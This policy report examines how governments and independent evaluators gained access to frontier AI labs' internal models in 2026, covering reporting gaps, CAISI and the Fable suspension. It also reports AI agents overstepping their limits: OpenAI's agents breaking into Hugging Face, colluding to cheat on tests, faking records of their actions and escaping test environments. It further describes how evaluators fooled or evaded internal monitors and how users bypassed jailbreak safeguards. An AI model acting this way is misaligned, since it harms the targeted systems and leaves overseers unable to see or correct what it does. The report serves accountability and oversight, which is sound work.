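UK AISI has one of the best-funded government testing teams, but it cannot require companies to provide a model. In September 2026 it published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. That month the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes these events and adds that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

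The US government reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The decision allowed American companies to share unreleased models with UK AISI but did not require them to. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Asked how secure the access was, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

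Britain thus depends on both a foreign company and that company's government. Britain's technical skill gives the company a reason to cooperate, because good testers find flaws it has missed, but that skill could not protect Britain from a decision by the US government. The US government's own agreements with companies are voluntary, but it can pass laws that bind companies based in the country and can press them in other ways.

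The EU's large market gives it a different kind of influence. A company that wants European customers has to accept the Commission's powers, but it can delay a model's European release while using the model elsewhere. A country with neither a large market nor a testing institute usually has to wait for the public release or rely on what other governments choose to share. If the model makes hacking much easier, that could be too late to protect the country's hospitals and banks.

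### Why internal systems escape the rules

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses in four American and European frameworks into three gaps. One is unclear scope, as with "extensively" in the state laws and the disputed phrases in the AI Act. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a sharper version of this problem. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme and forbid them to deploy a model that did not comply. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban could never apply to a model that the company kept for internal use.

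The rules also leave a gap because they check systems at particular moments, while internal systems change all the time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything new if it judged each change to be minor. Suppose the company reports again only when a single update raises the model's score on a research test by at least five points. Ten updates of three points each would raise the score by 30 points without triggering a report. The company could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it reported, but the American laws let it choose whether to do so.

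The EU's code does somewhat better. It requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, and lists access to additional tools as one possible cause. However, the company still decides whether a change is material. A company can also adapt an internal system into several versions for different tasks, so the version it assessed may no longer be the one its researchers use most.

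Officials still can't ask about a system they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper argue that under the federal bill, a company could breach its duty to take part by running a highly capable internal system for years, and no one would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it. The Commission's new powers are similarly limited, because they help it question a known company about a known model but not discover that a new one exists.

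These gaps are hard to close because a single use of AI can be both research and ordinary business. An agent that speeds up the training of its successor is doing useful work for the company while the company is still developing it. Kwon and Casper compare two ways to define what the rules should cover:

- A rule could depend on what the system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it control sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description.
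- A rule could depend on a quantity, such as the total computing power the company uses to run the model internally. Officials could check this more easily, but a heavily used system might be harmless and a lightly used one dangerous.

They don't recommend either. They also discuss requiring companies to keep records that inspectors can examine and to submit test data with their quarterly summaries. A government could enforce these duties by restricting a company's public releases until it complies. That would give officials some power over internal systems, but it would have little effect on a company content to keep its best model to itself.

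### What fuller reports would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 example disclosures about internal use, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Companies could use them to complete the reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code require. They also broaden the definition of an internally deployed model to include any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise a company could stop reporting on its main research agent by releasing it.

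Of the 15, the paper would give priority to four that it considers especially useful and easy to provide:

- which kinds of worrying behaviour the company watches for in its models, and how it plans to respond;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

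The last of these would tell officials most about human oversight. If experts reviewed 95% of changes in one quarter and 60% in the next, the government would have a reason to ask questions even without knowing how fast the models were improving. But the priority list omits one sign of automation among the 15, how computing power is divided between internal and public models. A government that asked only for the four priorities would therefore learn more about safety than about acceleration. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing a large shift towards internal use could lead competitors to speed up their own automated research, so they suggest reporting such figures confidentially or in general terms.

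The paper recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. The public would receive a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details. Regular reports would also cover research agents that aren't tied to a particular product release, since system cards can easily leave these agents out.

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the federal government require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would need some way to check these disclosures. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since a written record exposes a false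 statement only if the truth comes out later. Checking would require access to companies' internal systems. OpenAI agreed in November to give four independent evaluators this kind of access (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but they are private organisations, not government officials.

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would make CAISI the main US institution for overseeing frontier AI. It says recursive self-improvement may be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, and that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. CAISI would develop measurements with companies, academics and national security agencies. Developers would share their own figures with CAISI, and independent assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would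 also examine highly capable internal deployments and how companies monitor them.

Separately, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Once the federal system was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

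Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including agreed measurements of self-improvement and enough qualified assessors. Congress could override state laws in a single vote, but building the federal replacement would take years. If Congress acted too early, California's quarterly summaries might stop before CAISI had anything to replace them.

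Khan also considers it a serious flaw that a missed deadline would grant automatic permission, because the requirement would weaken as CAISI got busier. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and CAISI can complete 20 evaluations on time. The companies could release the other ten without a finished evaluation. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She estimates that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI receives now. She expects the main difficulty to be paying experts enough to keep them from joining the companies.

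Khan worries more about who would design the measurements. CAISI would officially write the methods, but the companies would help develop them and supply the data. She argues that whoever defines the measure of self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. For example, a company could favour a measure based on public benchmarks, which would leave out its internal models. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them, and keep the final say. She also asks why the government should build a private industry of assessors to examine about five companies when its own staff could do the work, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

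Khan argues that a duty to monitor self-improvement can't bind anyone until researchers agree how to measure it. This is convincing for a rule that limits development above a certain level, but less convincing for a duty to report, because companies already keep some of the relevant figures. CAISI could start collecting those figures while researchers debate what they mean.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed, a power officials would not have under OpenAI's plan. But any check before public release comes after the company's researchers have started using the model. The periodic assessments in OpenAI's plan would give officials a better view of that earlier stage, provided the assessors could see the internal systems and not just the company's figures about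 them.

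## Did access change what governments decided in 2026?

Access informed government decisions in at least two of five prominent cases from 2026. In the spring, news of what an Anthropic model could do led a White House opposed to AI regulation to start vetting models. In June, government testing probably helped end a ban on another Anthropic model, although officials don't seem to have relied on such testing when they imposed the ban. In the other cases, officials either kept their reasons private or learned of an incident too late to affect it.

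### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to a small group of organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It committed $100 million to this effort, called Project Glasswing. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that governments were relying on a company's goodwill. No regulator could have demanded the restriction, and according to the article no government could have prevented a wider release.

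The White House changed course within weeks. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, but by early May his staff were considering a new order that would give the government a formal role in vetting models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Commerce Department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Until then, only OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency was already using it.

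Officials could draw on Anthropic's public claims, conversations with the company and their own use of the model. UK AISI provided independent evidence in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which found that progress on its hacking tests had outpaced the earlier trend. Axios' account of the change in Washington does not mention the British results, so they may have had little influence there. Anthropic's claims alone might have been enough to alarm the White House, but a company can have reasons to exaggerate what its product can do, and officials who could try the model did not have to rely on those claims.

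Keeping Biden's order might have better prepared officials. It required companies to share the results of safety tests, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Keeping the order would have made the most difference for Google, Microsoft and xAI, because Anthropic was already giving the government models to test.

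The Mythos case is good evidence that information about a dangerous ability can change policy, even under an administration that dislikes regulation. It is weaker evidence that officials need close access to research, because Anthropic itself announced the most important fact.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners received, but has safeguards that block most requests related to hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models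 off for everyone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the order arrives at 5:21 pm |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 |
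| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Officials heard about the problem from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had been testing Fable. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Jassy mentioned his researchers' finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. But Politico, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, reports that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If Politico is right, officials were already looking for weaknesses; otherwise, they learned of this one largely by luck.

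The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. The company says officials gave it 90 minutes to remove the models and had never told it they considered Fable a national security threat. A White House official said export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours", and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes an effort of around 24 hours to persuade Anthropic. Both accounts could be partly true. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon on 12 June, and he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later. If that was noon in Washington, the order came a little over five hours after the first contact, including the 90-minute ultimatum. Much of the 24 hours would then have been discussion within the government.

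### Why officials acted, and what critics said

The government's main stated reason was that the bypass would give ordinary users the hacking abilities of Mythos. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same bypass, but their evidence is unclear, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company.

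Critics mainly disputed the first reason. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, said the findings should never have led to export controls. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed, but thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris's judgement supports it.

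Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI, attributed the decision to a mixture of real security concerns, politics and a lack of context about frontier AI, according to Cognitive Revolution. He also said that the official explanation kept changing and eventually focused on SK Telecom, a South Korean company that was due to receive expanded access. Politics is hard to rule out because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and Anthropic was suing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and because outsiders could not tell whether safety or hostility to the company was behind it.

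The technical criticism makes a persuasive case that the bypass probably added little to what attackers could already do, but it can't show whether officials had intelligence about a Chinese group. If they did, an outside expert who had read only Amazon's report could not judge that intelligence.

### What the government's own testers knew

Some of the missing context was available inside the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also said at launch that narrower bypasses probably existed. An official who knew this would not have been surprised by a report of a narrower bypass, and would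 have asked whether it allowed anything that other public models did not.

It is unclear whether anyone asked CAISI. The officials named in the press accounts came from the White House, the Treasury and the senior ranks of the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have asked it to quickly compare Fable with its competitors. Anthropic's statement on the evening of the order included a first comparison, which suggests CAISI could have done its own within a few days.

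Officials might reply that they could not wait, because they could reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack on a bank. That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for keeping the public version offline for more than two weeks, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

Testing probably had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. In a letter seen by Bloomberg, he also cited promises about future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's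 Fable 5 AI model*).

Even then, test results may not have been decisive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. If CAISI did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, its finding was as much a reason not to impose the ban as a reason to end it.

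Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if other models could do the same things. A source familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. That seems plausible if the dispute was about the bypass, but a severity score would not have settled a disagreement about trust or Chinese access. It would also be odd for officials to judge AI companies on a scale the companies wrote, unless someone independent had checked it.

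### The release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners approved by the government. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the request to concern about the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited preview on 26 June, and the company announced a wide release in July after further negotiations.

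Officials could have tested the model under CAISI's agreement with OpenAI. But it is unclear which tests, if any, led to the request, or what changed between the preview and the wide release. Altman called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release the model. Taken literally, the White House's statement means the final choice was OpenAI's.

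OpenAI may have cooperated more because it feared the government's authority than because of anything officials found in the model. It had just seen a competitor lose its newest products within hours. OpenAI also had commercial and security reasons to release the model gradually, and had already offered restricted versions of GPT-5.5 to cybersecurity specialists.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. Officials could have told OpenAI, and preferably the public, what they would test and which results would allow a wide release. Outsiders could then have checked whether the evidence affected the decision.

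### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's reporting, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For a week after the attack, an official who knew everything OpenAI's managers knew would not have known who was responsible.

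Testing finished models could not have filled this gap, because OpenAI's own monitoring and containment failed. Testing can also cause incidents. IFP reports that UK AISI and Anthropic later disclosed similar but less elaborate ones.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Some members of Congress had already introduced bills to address late or missing reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use. If those 72 hours began when OpenAI discovered its role, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. With such a requirement in place, officials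 could have received a report weeks before OpenAI published its account in August, but too late to help them stop the attack.

### The Australian government portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. The government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September.

Officials could have used that time to find out which files the agent had opened, correct the portal's permissions and warn other agencies. Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. If an agency keeps access records for 60 days, for example, it will have deleted the record of a visit by the time a report arrives 84 days later.

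It is unclear how much of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice the visit and how much from waiting to report it. As with Anthropic's visa applications, a legal deadline would shorten only the wait to report. The Californian and New York deadlines might not have helped Australia, because companies send those reports to state officials and may not have to report an incident like this one. Australia would have needed its own reporting rule or an agreement with the governments that receive such reports.

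Pre-release access to OpenAI's models would have made little difference to Australia here. The company could notify a government promptly without sharing any of its research, provided it had detected the incident.

### Could officials use what they saw?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that companies never released. It had agreements with only two developers at the time. Evaluating as many models from each of five developers over the same period would take two and a half times the capacity. CAISI's budget is small for this work, even if it is the $15 million a year that Axios reported rather than the Associated Press's $10 million.

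IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and had previously proposed increasing its staff to 184. That is about $457,000 per employee to cover pay, equipment and computing power. At the same rate, CAISI's present budget would support between 22 and 33 people. The Next Web reports that CAISI has nearly 200 employees, which is hard to reconcile with its budget or with IFP's proposal to increase staff to 184.

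Computing power limits what testers can find. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in every 1,000 attempts at a task. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If each attempt cost $20 in computing power, checking for this one behaviour would cost $60,000, and the testers would have to repeat the work for the next model. Anthropic has offered the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with staff to work beside its evaluators. That would help CAISI, but the government's tests would then depend on resources from a company whose models it tests.

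UK AISI already has roughly the budget that IFP wants for CAISI, so it can pay for many more specialists and repeated tests. But in the Fable case, although UK AISI had tested the safeguards, Britain had no say in the American order, and British users lost access along with everyone else.

Recruiting staff will take longer than raising the budget. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of AI PhDs go into government, and that the administration had sidelined CAISI. CAISI's frequent changes of director have probably made recruitment harder. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, has also recommended $50–100 million a year for CAISI, so a larger budget has some support on the right.

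IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to be able to advise the whole government. The decision on Fable supports this, because more testers would not have helped if the officials making it did not ask for their results.

### Weighing the cases

| Decision or incident | Did access inform the government's response? | What was missing |
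|---|---|---|
| Mythos and the turn towards vetting | Yes, although Anthropic announced the main fact publicly | Legal authority over the release |
| The order against Fable | Apparently very little | Technical advice and agreed criteria |
| The lifting of that order | Probably | A published account of the tests |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Stated criteria |
| Hugging Face | Not before or during the attack | Early detection by OpenAI |
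| The Australian portal | No | Prompt notice to the government |

The US government became more willing to use its power, but its ability to decide when to use it grew more slowly. In April, Just Security claimed that no government could have stopped a release. That looked too strong by June, when the Commerce Department stopped one, though it is unclear whether the department had the legal authority. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls are designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas Anthropic's models stayed in the United States and customers used them over the internet. A clearer law would settle who may stop a release, but officials would still need someone to tell them whether a reported weakness matters.

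These cases offer limited support for close access. Better use of existing test results could have improved the decision on Fable, and a duty to report incidents could have helped Australia. Neither requires officials to follow a company's research day by day. The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for closer access, because OpenAI's own staff took a week to identify their agents as the attackers. An independent observer of OpenAI's internal tests might have noticed sooner, but only if they could see the right records and knew what to look for.

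Five cases are weak evidence of how often access informs government decisions about frontier AI. Even if they were a random sample and access informed two of them, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such decisions that access informs would run from about 5% to 85%. The real uncertainty is greater because these cases attracted attention. If CAISI's testers persuaded a company to fix a model before release, the public may never have heard about it. The Next Web presumes that CAISI's evaluations influenced policy but cites no example.

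The cases also influenced one another. Alarm about Mythos made the White House more sensitive to weaknesses in Fable, and the order against Fable made OpenAI more likely to cooperate over GPT-5.6. All five cases involve the same two companies, and the US government made every major decision in the first three. An administration on better terms with Anthropic might have reacted differently to the same phone call from Amazon.

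Governments could collect better evidence. Before each test of a new model, officials could write down what they would do without the results, and afterwards record what they did and why. If the results rarely changed the plan across dozens of tests, more access to models would probably be a poor use of money. If the results often changed it, auditors could check later whether the new decisions had turned out better than the original plans would have.

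## Can independent evaluators look on the government's behalf?

A government that lacks the staff or legal power to examine AI companies could rely on private evaluators who report what they find. In 2026 a few outside researchers worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses the companies had missed. But the companies decided whom to admit and what to show them, and had some control over what the public could read.

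### Why use an intermediary?

Private evaluators may know more about frontier AI than officials do. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that private bodies should check developers' claims because governments struggle to recruit experts, buy technology and run operations efficiently. CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of director support his argument. One evaluator can also serve several governments. METR works with UK AISI and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

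Evaluators can start quickly if the company agrees. METR and Redwood Research had people at OpenAI in July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Senator Hawley didn't open his inquiry until September.

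A company may also be more open with people who can't fine it or ban its products. The order against Claude Fable 5, which followed Amazon's warning to officials, gave developers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. But evaluators without official powers can't compel a company to cooperate.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Ball's model is the financial audit, in which private auditors check a company's accounts under public oversight. He estimates that the average audit fee is less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue, a rough figure he obtained with OpenAI's coding agent. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 0.10% would be $50 million, five times what CAISI receives in a year.

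Federal agencies would oversee the private bodies in his plan. These bodies would report their findings both publicly and privately, and could also write reports for the government on how automated AI research affects jobs, competition and national security.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting principles that apply to every company. AI safety has no equivalent standards, so an AI auditor can only check a developer against its own plan. A developer that promises to monitor all of its agents' activity and manages 95% would fail its audit, while one that promises "appropriate" monitoring and covers 40% might pass.

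Ball accepts that checking AI companies will almost certainly differ from auditing financial accounts, and hopes the private bodies will help write technical standards. Until those standards exist, each audit will depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

Evidence about AI is also harder to confirm than financial evidence. An accountant auditing a company can ask its bank to confirm the balance, but nobody outside an AI developer holds a second copy of its agents' logs. The developer may also change its safeguards during the review, whereas annual accounts cover a year that has already ended.

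Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits but, according to Ball, did not specify who would do them, what qualifications auditors would need, or who would judge the auditors. Legislators removed the requirement, which Ball thinks was probably for the better. He warns that private auditing could become a box-checking exercise, fall under the industry's influence, or cost too much for new companies.

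### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

Embedded assessments go further than checking a company's plan, because evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. In a paper published on 21 September 2026, Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before the assessment begins.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
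|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuously |
| When do reviews happen? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
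| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee first, then the board; eventually a government if they fail to act |

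Evaluators examining monitoring would check whether it covers what agents do, recognises harmful behaviour, and alerts someone in time. Security controls and permissions determine what an agent can reach if monitoring fails. When they wrote their paper, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested these controls.

Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developer intended. To assess it, evaluators need checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, because a worrying tendency can appear during training and leave no visible trace in the finished model. Researchers who studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 found that the model remarked more often that someone might be testing it, with the rate rising from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

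The paper recommends using systems, staff and documents together so that evaluators can compare them. For example, a policy might say that a person reviews every serious warning, while staff say they have no time to do so. An evaluator could trigger a harmless test warning and see whether anyone reviews it.

Evaluators should stay at a developer continuously because its internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. If that isn't possible, the next best option is scheduled reviews, with follow-up after important events. A developer that chooses the date of each review can invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits avoid this, but they are hard to organise when evaluators need security checks and company devices before they start.

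The agreement should entitle evaluators to any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. It should also protect them from lawsuits over good-faith testing. Developers also worry that a court may force them to hand over what evaluators write. For example, a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

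The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information from the published report, but the evaluators would control the rest and say whether the omissions affect their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but if a developer used it, the public might learn only that a review had happened.

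Governments come last in the order of escalation, and Charnock and colleagues expect that step to follow as the practice matures.

### What evaluators found at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic as a kind it didn't monitor. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also failed to monitor some helper agents, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when they had been warned about the attack.

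Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But the assessment covered only part of the monitoring system, and METR's account doesn't mention testing whether staff reviewed warnings promptly. It also doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw.

The second investigation took place at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor planned to spend two days there but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used without permission. Reading the entries at ten seconds each would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours.

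The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI systems, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis often gave too much credence to the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

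The investigators showed that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on tests. But OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack, even though the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their actions.

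In October METR and Redwood disclosed another review, which had run at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the review, so the findings describe the version in use on or before 21 July.

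METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how their staff used and monitored AI. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or inventing results.

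METR designed this exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to release a model. It can therefore cover systems that companies never release, which most government testing misses. It also lets officials compare developers, which they can't do from a three-week visit to one company.

METR took part in all four exercises. A government that relied on this evidence would depend largely on the staff and judgement of one non-profit.

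### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an external review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk staff. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, and promised that this access would be "employee-like".

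On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a weaker commitment than Altman's because an external auditor might work only from documents the company selects.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

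- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will look for problems during training.
- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two also plan another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
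- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI says it gives the assessors "deep access". According to ITPro, this includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The table compares them with the September pledges.

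| | Pledged in September | Agreed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Anthropic: ongoing | Apollo: four months |
| Systems | Access like an employee's | Models, data and code chosen for each task |
| Staff | Access like an employee's | Apollo: employees approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic: no removing findings just because they are unfavourable | Apollo: the same rule, but OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion |

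Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible and their work valuable, and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI mentioned the White House accord but not the stronger September pledge, which he reads as an apparent retreat from that pledge. He hopes the company will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

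In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other critics focus on the assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

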